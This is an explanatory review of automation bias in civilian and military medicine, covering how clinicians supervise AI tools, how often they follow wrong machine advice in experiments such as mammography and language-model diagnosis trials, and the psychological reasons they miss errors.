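# Automation bias and the human supervision of machines in civilian and military medicine

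## What is automation bias, and what does a supervisor of a medical machine control?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. It matters in medicine because hospitals now use software that reads scans, warns of dangerous prescriptions and adjusts drug doses, and because armed forces want similar tools for medics in the field. These systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a supervisor, a clinician or medic whose job is to check the output and to correct or stop the system. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's role as changing from decision-maker to reviewer, who accepts, rejects or revises the software's output.

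*Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), gives an example of the supervisor's role in an ordinary clinic visit. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule that she judges to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy and perhaps further unnecessary care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If she overrides it and the tool is right, the patient's cancer treatment starts late and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

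The patient bears most of the burden of a needless biopsy, while the endocrinologist faces the paperwork and legal risk of overriding the flag. She therefore has a reason to go along with the flag whether or not she believes it.

### The errors and their names

Researchers use several overlapping terms for what can go wrong between a person and an automated system.

| Term | Meaning | Clinical example |
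|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Giving the system's output more weight than the evidence warrants | A junior doctor trusts the computer's reading of a heart tracing over the tracing itself |
| Commission error | Acting on wrong advice from the system | A doctor withholds a safe medicine because of a false alert |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the system gave no warning | A doctor prescribes two drugs that interact dangerously, and no alert appears |
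| Complacency | Checking the system less often than its reliability warrants | After months without a fault, a nurse rarely compares a pump's settings with the patient's condition |
| Overreliance | Accepting advice that is wrong | The endocrinologist orders a biopsy of a harmless cyst because of the flag |
| Underreliance | Rejecting advice that is right | A doctor overrides a correct alert and prescribes a harmful drug |

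Kathleen Mosier, of NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois, developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues reported a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots given this advice, 75% followed it, while 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays and attributed both omission and commission errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

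On that definition, the person errs by taking the cue as a shortcut and not looking further. *Automation bias*, a review centred on health care by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), defines the bias more loosely as the tendency to over-rely on automation. The looser definition has the advantage of covering people who look at all the evidence they need and still follow the wrong advice.

People also miss errors when no machine is involved, so an experiment on automation bias needs a comparison without the machine. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. In a third of the scenarios, the software gave a correct alert. In another third, it gave no alert for the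 dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. The remaining third had no checking software. The program included a standard drug reference, and the students were told to check every alert against it.

Students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios without software and in 77.8% with the faulty software. Only the difference of 28.7 percentage points is evidence that the software made them worse, because they already missed about half of the errors without it. In the same experiment, students also showed the opposite failing, underreliance, when they overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios. Lyell and colleagues count these cases as omission errors because a dangerous drug got through.

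In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* takes their work as its starting point. Misuse corresponds to overreliance and disuse to underreliance. A hospital that measures only misuse could appear to improve its clinicians by teaching them to distrust every alert, and patients would then lose the benefit of the correct ones.

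Complacency concerns how people monitor automated systems. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring how prone people are to it, lists three conditions on which most definitions agree: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some proper rate, and performs badly as a result. The proper rate depends partly on how often the system fails, so a pump that fails every day needs more checks than one that fails once a year. Even a nurse who checks at the proper rate can miss a fault that begins just after she has looked. A missed fault is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless someone has worked out how often she should have looked. Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects, but Parasuraman and Manzey combined them in one model based on attention in *Complacency and bias in human use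 of automation* (2010).

Suppose the endocrinologist orders the biopsy and the nodule proves benign. The hospital's records would show overreliance, but not the reason for it. She may have given the flag too much weight, which would be automation bias. Or the tool may have a better record than she has on nodules of this kind, in which case deferring to it was reasonable and she was unlucky. She may also have disbelieved the flag and ordered the biopsy to protect herself from a lawsuit. Training might help with the bias but would do little about the fear of being sued.

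### Who acts if the supervisor does nothing

Medical systems differ in how much they do by themselves, and a simple way to sort them is by what happens when the supervisor does nothing.

With decision support, the software recommends or predicts, and nothing happens until a clinician decides what to do. For example, software that reads chest X-rays usually marks a shadow on the film, and the radiologist then looks at it and writes the report. The thyroid tool is also decision support.

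A closed-loop infusion controller, by contrast, repeatedly measures something such as blood pressure, compares it with a target and adjusts the flow of a drug while a nurse or medic monitors it. It acts unless the supervisor stops it, so her inaction counts as approval. She has to notice any problem in time, perhaps without an alarm. The main dangers in this arrangement are omission errors and complacency, whereas a tool that only gives advice exposes its user to commission errors as well.

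Other systems act without review. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial of software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Among 900 people with diabetes, the software detected 87.2% of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease. It therefore missed about 13 in every 100 people who had the disease, and no specialist read the images at the point of care to catch those cases.

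A battlefield triage tool is harder to classify. If it ranks casualties by urgency and the medic chooses whom to treat first, it is decision support. But a medic with thirty wounded and a few minutes may be unable to rank them herself, in which case she treats them in the software's order. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, call this decision substitution. They argue that a product sold as decision support replaces the decision when nobody could assess the basis for its recommendation within a reasonable clinical time. A triage tool that requested evacuation by itself unless the medic objected would belong in the same category as the infusion controller, even if its maker called it decision support.

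The kind of device therefore does not determine how independently it operates. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a study of European rules for medical software, describes a system that reads prostate MRI scans. It can rule out disease on some scans, and it sends the uncertain ones to manual review. The same product thus operates with different degrees of independence from one scan to the next, as would a chest X-ray reader that cleared normal films by itself.

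Clinicians can also set a machine's limits in advance. In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta gives the example of UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2025. UpDoc gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, within targets and limits that clinicians choose, and it can withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help. The clinician's main decision is what limits to set, and it comes before any particular dose.

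### Control over a case and control over a system

The endocrinologist can reject the flag on this nodule because she has case control, the power to accept, change or reject the output for one patient. Her role as the tool's reviewer does not give her system control, which is the power to change, configure, restrict or withdraw the system itself. She cannot raise the threshold at which the tool flags a cyst, or take the tool out of the clinic. If it regularly mistakes a certain kind of cyst for cancer, she has to correct the mistake separately for each patient.

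*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes a similar point about endoscopists, who may be unable to inspect a system's training data, alter its updates or detect by themselves that its performance has drifted. Drift is hard to detect partly because one clinician sees few cases. Suppose the endocrinologist scans twenty benign nodules a month and the tool's rate of false flags doubles from 5% to 10%. She would then see an average of two false flags a month instead of one. But even at the old rate, she would see two or more in about one month out of four by chance. A hospital that pooled the results of all its clinics could spot the change much sooner.

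Who holds system control depends on the product. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that risk scores in emergency departments are often built locally, that radiology software is regulated as a medical device, and that the generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product. A hospital can rebuild a score that its own staff wrote. It can decline to use a manufacturer's software for reading scans but usually cannot rewrite it, and it has even less control over a general-purpose model that serves millions of other customers.

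Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, draw nearly the same line between two kinds of authority. Output-level authority lets a reviewer amend or reject one document. System-level authority extends to recurrent defects, workflow rules and whether the institution keeps using the software. They developed the distinction from 64 public Reddit threads, only seven of which concerned AI documentation or communication, so their work cannot show how common the problem is. They usefully add that a reviewer without the final say may still have an effective route for raising a problem, and they treat that arrangement as acceptable shared oversight. The endocrinologist would not need the power to reprogram the tool if her reports of false flags reached someone who had to answer them and could act on them.

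Military writers draw a similar distinction when they discuss weapons. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that in high-stakes settings people control a system mainly when they design it, and that real-time human oversight cannot reliably make up for a poorly built system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system and concludes that doctrine, training and certification can embed automation bias. Neither work deals with medicine, but if the point carries over, system control includes power over how an organisation teaches people to use a machine as well as over the software.

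### What makes control usable

A supervisor who can reject a machine's output has little control if they cannot tell when to reject it. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of studies on AI in nursing, applies this point to required signatures, which document that a review step took place but do not show that the signer had real authority over the result. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four requirements for real oversight, which Duke Health's *Comment* summarises as knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene.

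Time is often what a supervisor lacks most. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* points out that clinicians look after several patients at once and make hundreds of decisions a day, which leaves little attention for each piece of AI output. Software may save some time. One clinician in the discussions that Atiku and colleagues studied always read the AI's summary of a patient's record and added what was missing, but estimated that the tool still at least halved the work. Another participant in the same thread expected managers to fill any time saved with more patients.

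Information can be missing even when the output is easy to read. In another of those threads, an AI-written discharge summary for the next clinician described the patient's treatment but left out the reasons for it. To check such a summary, the clinician has to go back to the original notes, and sometimes to the people who wrote them. Saadeh and colleagues describe a similar failure in an algorithm that plans discharges. It may recommend home physiotherapy for a patient who cannot walk on level ground, without data showing that the patient lives up several flights of stairs. A nurse who has talked to the family can catch a problem that a reviewer who sees only the algorithm's input data would probably miss.

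The skill a supervisor needs also varies with the kind of control. The endocrinologist reads ultrasound images well enough to judge the nodule, but she would need statistics and the results of many patients to judge the tool. Those who hold system control need the same four conditions in another form. A hospital committee with the power to withdraw the tool can do little with that power if nobody collects records of overrides, or if a contract makes withdrawal too expensive.

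The thyroid case is weakest on freedom to disagree. The endocrinologist has the formal right to override the flag, and we can assume she has enough time and a clear image. But she also knows that overriding it means extra work today and perhaps a claim against her later, while accepting it requires no explanation. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it. According to Toro-Tobon and colleagues, this approach shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

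That leaves one question for experiments, whether supervisors catch the machine's errors, and one for ethics and law, whether the role makes them responsible for what they cannot control. Good experimental results would not settle the second question, because an endocrinologist who caught nearly every false flag would still have had no say in how often the tool produced them.

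## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice from a machine?

Published rates range from about 7% to more than 60%, partly because some clinicians defer far more than others and partly because researchers have measured different things. A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt covered how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and how to reduce it. Most of the experiments below are more recent and concern either image-reading software or language models that suggest a diagnosis.

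### How researchers measure it

In ordinary practice nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong, so researchers usually take cases with a known answer, attach a wrong recommendation to some of them and record what clinicians decide. They then compare how clinicians perform with wrong advice to how they perform with correct advice or no advice, or to the answers they gave before seeing the advice.

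Comparing clinicians' accuracy with wrong advice to their accuracy with correct advice tends to give the largest effect. If they get 80% of cases right with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice, the 30-point gap includes both the benefit of the correct advice and the harm of the wrong advice. Comparing wrong advice with no advice, as Lyell and colleagues did with medical students, isolates the harm.

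*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows how much it can matter to measure how often physicians make the same mistake without advice. Physicians held simulated consultations while an AI system suggested diagnoses, which only some of them could see. The physician's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. The same symptoms can evidently lead a doctor and a machine to the same wrong diagnosis. Only the difference of about 16 percentage points could be due to the advice, and it was not statistically significant.

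In the third comparison, clinicians commit to an answer before they see the advice and can then change it. This shows which right answers they abandoned, though clinicians also change answers on second thought, without deferring to the machine. In a study of ear images, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians corrected 384 of their errors after seeing the AI's recommendation and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, their first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so they cannot have been deferring to the AI when they changed it.

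Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, use two measures that build on this design. Both count only the cases in which the clinician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the clinician changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
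- Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the clinician kept ÷ all cases in which the first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

A clinician who always takes the advice scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. A perfect supervisor would score 100% on both, while someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would score about 50% on both. Neither figure means much alone, because a high self-reliance score can come from good judgement or from never looking at the advice. If clinicians switch to wrong advice (100% minus their self-reliance) as often as they switch to right advice, they are not telling good advice from bad.

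### Mammograms and incisions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, is the usual benchmark. In the study, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer after being shown a category suggested by an AI tool. The tool was simulated, and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong, according to Sánchez. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

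Experience helped, but a fall of 37 points among the most experienced readers is still very large. The falls are measured from readers' accuracy with right suggestions rather than without the tool, so they overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions. Some errors may also not have come from following the tool, because a reader could have chosen a wrong category other than the one it suggested.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found an even sharper split by experience among 21 clinicians who judged written cases of possible autism. When the software's suggestion was wrong, trainees got none of the cases right, while fully trained clinicians got two thirds right. But the software was wrong about only two of the eight children, so the result could depend on something peculiar to those two cases.

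AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a more recent experiment with a commercial tool, which Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues published in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. These were omission errors, because the readers passed over cancers when the tool gave no warning, although they had been able to find many of them alone. Everyone read without the tool first, so practice could have affected the second round, but it is unlikely to have made readers miss more cancers.

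Chen's readers did not make the matching commission errors. On healthy mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with the tool. One possible reason is that the tool marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 and showed the score beside the mark, so a low score may have reassured readers about a region they would otherwise have worried about. On one healthy mammogram, where the marks had scores of 35 and 10, the number of readers who raised a false alarm dropped from six to two with the tool. A single figure for "following wrong advice" would have hidden that the tool misled readers when it left cancers unmarked, even though its false marks helped them.

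Surgeons, by contrast, did accept wrong positive advice. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on robotic surgery in which 19 surgeons saw AI overlays that suggested where to cut. They accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the right ones, a difference of only 16 percentage points. The surgeons were not following blindly, since they rejected nearly a quarter of the right overlays, but their rejections were only loosely related to the errors. A surgeon might have picked the same wrong line unaided, so the acceptance rate does not measure how many of the 43 wrong choices the overlays caused.

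### The trial of AI-trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026), a randomized trial published in NEJM AI, tested 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

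Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Everyone could use conventional diagnostic resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The 22 physicians in the control group were offered the recommendations as the model had produced them, while the other 22 were offered a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's entry in a clinical register, describes the errors as subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by trained doctors. Because the errors were planted, the result depends little on how good ChatGPT-4o was or how much later models have improved.

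Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. Under the plan in *Trust or Verify?* (2025), another registration of the same trial, participating physicians earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported and opposed each one, the final choice, and sensible next steps. The main outcome therefore measured reasoning over the whole case as well as the final answer.

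Physicians with unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). On the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

The 11.6-point gap is an average across all six cases, including three in which the advice had no planted errors. If the errors did no harm on those three, physicians in the flawed group must have scored about 62% on the other three to end up with 73.3% overall. The unadjusted loss would then be about 23 points for each case with bad advice. Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger still.

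Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but not whether the training helped. The trial also had no group without AI. The 14-point difference is between physicians given ordinary ChatGPT advice and physicians given partly sabotaged advice, so it does not show whether the second group would have done better or worse with no AI advice.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise the different objection that any wrong information harms reasoning, whatever its source. A mistaken referral letter or a senior colleague's confident guess might have lowered the scores just as much. If so, the trial measured the effect of misinformation in general, not an effect specific to automation. Qazi and colleagues cannot rule this out because both of their groups received advice from the same machine.

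The experiment lacks a control group that receives the same flawed recommendations, word for word, but believes a human colleague wrote them. A full version would have four groups, with correct or flawed advice labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a colleague. If flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points under both labels, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right about this task. If it lowered them by 14 points under the ChatGPT label and 6 under the colleague's, the 8-point difference would be due to the machine. The researchers would also need to record how many physicians chose to read the advice under each label, since people may be more or less willing to consult a colleague than a chatbot. A fifth group with no advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

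Which explanation is right makes no difference to the patient, and a hospital deciding whether to install such a tool needs to know the total loss. The objection matters more for the choice of remedy. Warnings about the limits of AI make sense if physicians trust machines too much, but physicians who are swayed by any suggestion they see before making up their own minds need protection from early suggestions in general. The same group has since tried one remedy, a set of behavioural nudges, on 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

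### Physicians who answered first

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues applied the two reliance measures to CORA, a system in which a language model searches medical texts and answers with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and finally kept or changed their own answer.

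With the AI's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They switched to right advice in about 64% of the cases where their first answer was wrong (relative AI reliance of 64.3%). They switched to wrong advice in about 35% of the cases where their first answer was right (relative self-reliance of 64.6%), so they could to some extent tell right advice from wrong.

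Chanda and colleagues conclude that this was not automation bias, which they think would drive self-reliance towards zero. That is a demanding standard, since a physician can give advice too much weight and still often resist it. A better reason for caution about the label is that, in the 219 cases where only one of them was right, CORA was right in 171 and the physician in 48. Some of the 17 switches to wrong advice may therefore have been reasonable decisions.

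More worryingly, CORA's citations seem to make physicians less likely to reject its wrong answers, although they also seem to work as intended when it is right. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought that none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought that at least one did. When CORA was right, physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted the correction in 77% of cases if they saw support for it and in 34% if they did not.

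This does not yet show that citations cause the deference. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer persuasive may have rated the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the citations or include a group that saw none. They also point out that the result on resisting wrong advice is based on only 48 decisions. Establishing whether citations cause deference would require an experiment that presented the same wrong answers with good citations, irrelevant citations or none.

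The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues behaved very differently. This much larger group, 223 people with an average of 15 years' experience, judged 24 sets of skin lesion images online. They rated each lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating on the same scale, and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 sets.

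In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, and the final answer was still wrong in 1,245 of these, so relative AI reliance was only 10%. Wrong advice led dermatologists to abandon 82 of 569 right answers, which gives a relative self-reliance of 85.6%. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average. The main failing here was underreliance, because the dermatologists were right on only about 63% of the images unaided and mostly did not accept corrections from an AI with 80% accuracy.

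The dermatologists' resistance to the AI's advice did not come from spotting its errors. By these measures, they switched in 10% of the cases where switching would have helped and in 14% of those where it did harm. The scoring may explain some of this. A rating counted as correct only between 1 and 40 for a benign lesion and between 61 and 100 for a malignant one. A dermatologist who moved from 35 to 45 on a benign lesion was therefore scored as abandoning a right answer, while one who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion got no credit. Küper and colleagues also measured how far they moved towards the advice. The dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way whether the advice was right or wrong, but slightly further when it was right.

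*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) likewise found a low rate among 28 pathology experts: wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of cases. But committing to an answer first may not be enough to protect specialists. Chanda's participants, who like Küper's worked in dermatology and answered first, gave way to wrong advice more than twice as often. Those in Chanda's study answered written questions instead of looking at lesions, received passages of text supporting the advice, and could change their minds by picking another option. Because the experiments differ in all these respects, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

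*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a partial explanation of the wider disagreement. Nine of the experiments it covers found automation bias and four did not. All four that found no bias had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that found it used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Where experts did realistic tasks and still showed the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. Figures from online workers are therefore a poor guide for hospitals. But the mammogram readers and Qazi's physicians were also doing tasks close to their own work, and wrong advice made their performance much worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability, which fits this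 pattern.

### What the experimental conditions do to the numbers

None of these experiments counted errors in routine care. They also differ in where the wrong advice came from and how much of it there was.

| Experiment | Source of the errors | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | A simulated tool | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed group | Planted in a real model's advice | 3 of 6 (50%) |
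| Küper and colleagues | Planted at random | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Chen's readers, in AuntMinnie | A commercial tool's own errors | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| Chanda and colleagues | A real model's own errors | About 1 in 8 |

A simulated tool lets researchers decide which advice is wrong, but its errors may not resemble real ones. Küper and colleagues chose their five errors without regard to difficulty, so some probably fell on lesions that any dermatologist would classify correctly. A real system is more likely to fail on hard cases, where the clinician is also unsure. Planted errors may therefore be easier to notice than real ones, but they do more damage when clinicians follow them, because the clinicians would have been right without the advice. Participants are also using the simulated tool for the first time, whereas a radiologist who has worked with the same product for a year may have learned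 how it tends to behave or stopped checking it.

The errors in an experiment can also be worse than any a tool would make by accident. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 experiment in which 225 physicians received advice on written neurocritical-care cases. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was not steered, and only two of them detected the manipulation. The experiment is useful evidence about sabotage, but the 49.4% figure probably overestimates how often physicians would make harmful decisions when an ordinary tool fails.

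Using written cases, or vignettes, can bias the estimates in either direction. A physician reading a vignette cannot examine the patient again, order another test or wait a day to see what develops, so the AI's advice is one of the few things to go on. This probably makes deference more common than at the bedside. On the other hand, Qazi's physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case and no other patients to attend to. They also lacked the defensive motive of the endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule, since they had no reason to fear a lawsuit if they overrode the machine. It is hard to say which influences are stronger. Sánchez concludes that existing studies show that reliance on AI can impair performance but do not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

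High error rates distort the results more predictably. Researchers need many errors to get enough observations from a few dozen clinicians, but this makes the average loss look much bigger than it would be with a better tool. If wrong advice lowers the score by 23 points on each affected case, as the Qazi results suggest, a tool that was wrong on 5% of cases would lower the average score by about one point compared with a tool that was never wrong. Cancer was also unusually common in Chen's test set. It was present in 40 of the 60 cases, while radiologists in the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews found about five or six cancers per thousand women.

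Frequent errors may also make clinicians more cautious. A clinician who has caught three mistakes in an hour has more reason to check the next suggestion than one who has seen none for a month. Clinicians could therefore follow a larger share of the wrong advice from a reliable tool than they did in any of these experiments, even though the total harm would be lower.

In Chanda and colleagues' data, CORA was wrong in about 12.5% of decisions. The physician had the right answer in about half of those and gave it up in about a third of that half, or one harmful switch in every 43 decisions. By a rough calculation, a tool that was wrong only 2% of the time would lead to one harmful switch in about 270 decisions if physicians behaved the same way. If the rarity of errors made them twice as likely to give way, the rate would be one in about 135. That is still far lower than with CORA, even though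 physicians would catch a smaller share of the tool's errors.

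## Why do trained people miss the machine's errors?

A clinician who accepts wrong advice may never have looked at the evidence, or may have looked at it and still followed the machine. Psychologists' main explanations are that people turn their attention to other tasks, checking takes effort, the first answer people see affects how they judge what they see next, people come to trust a machine with a good record, and people are bad at watching for rare events. These explanations predict different patterns of error, so experiments can partly separate them, although several may apply to the same clinician.

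### Attention to other tasks

A nurse who monitors an infusion pump also gives medicines, answers calls and talks to families. Her attention is limited, so she may watch the pump less closely if it seems to run itself. This explanation predicts that people miss more errors when they are busy and would catch most errors if the machine were their only concern.

The evidence is fairly good for monitoring tasks. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found that operators became complacent when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not prevent it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 review, errors are hardest to catch when the system has generally been reliable, the person supervising it is doing several tasks at once, and their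 shift is ending.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, mostly held that automation bias occurs only when people are multitasking. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, only six of them from health care, and found the bias in people with a single task too, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. The studies reported the bias in very different ways, and few reported whether the difference from a control condition was statistically significant, so the review is better evidence that the bias can occur without multitasking than of how large it is.

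The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues is consistent with this. They expected that interrupting the students in some scenarios would increase automation bias, but the interruptions made no difference. Laboratory interruptions are mild compared with a night on a busy ward, so the result does not show that workload is harmless. Still, competition for attention explains a missed pump fault much better than it explains why someone quietly reading one patient's scan accepts the wrong diagnosis.

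### The effort of checking

Some machine outputs are harder to check than others. A nurse can check an alarm that a patient has stopped breathing by looking at the patient. To check a prediction that the same patient will develop sepsis tomorrow, she might have to read days of notes and test results, and even then she might not know. If effort is what stops people from checking, they will check less and miss more errors as checking gets harder. Lyell and Coiera's finding that automation bias occurred mainly where verification was complex fits this explanation.

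The effort of checking also helps explain why a more reliable machine's errors can be harder to catch. If each check takes two minutes, a clinician who checks every case will find an error about every 20 minutes when the tool is wrong once in ten cases, but only about every seven hours when it is wrong once in 200. She has good reason to check the more reliable tool less often, and she will then miss a larger share of its errors. Reliability should therefore reduce detection most in tasks like diagnosis, where each check takes a lot of effort.

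In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) went back to the computer logs of the prescribing experiment to see what the students had looked up. Checking was about as easy as it could be, since the researchers had warned the students that the software could be wrong and shown them how to check it against the built-in drug reference.

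The software still reduced checking. In scenarios where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it without software, 26.6% with faulty software and 18.2% with correct software. Fewer students looked up the dangerous drug when the software failed to flag it than when they had no software. When the software did flag it, they looked it up about as often as without software. The alerts thus seem to have directed students to some drugs and away from others, including the dangerous drug when its alert was missing.

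Students who did not open the relevant reference generally made more errors. The researchers think reduced checking very probably caused the extra errors. But they varied only the software, and students chose what to look up, so part of the link may exist because careful students tend to check more and make fewer errors.

Many students checked the drug reference and still got the answer wrong, so a lack of effort doesn't fully explain the errors either. With faulty software, 46% missed the dangerous drug despite having opened the reference that identified it, compared with 35% of students without software. Of those who looked up a drug that the software had wrongly flagged, about 46% withheld it even though the reference contradicted the alert. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to perceive something in plain sight because their attention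 is elsewhere.

Lyell and Coiera concluded from their review that the mental load on the user should be reduced, but a result from the prescribing experiment complicates this advice. The students who missed dangerous drugs experienced a lower load than those who did not. They probably had an easier time because they had left the checking to the software, and they do not seem to have been overwhelmed.

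### The first answer seen

A physician who reads "pneumonia" beside an X-ray tends to start from that diagnosis and move too little away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* reports an experiment on chest X-rays in which physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. The researchers attributed this to physicians testing the AI's diagnosis instead of searching for evidence of their own. A physician who does this may work hard and still miss the right diagnosis.

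If anchoring is the main problem, clinicians who commit to their own answer before they see the machine's should do better. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, using an AI that got steadily worse. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

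Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal while looking at a picture of the sound. Half saw the AI's classification before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had arranged for it to be right on nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

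Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. From the second block on they did better than the AI, so they were correcting some of its errors, but they did worse than people working without it. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%).

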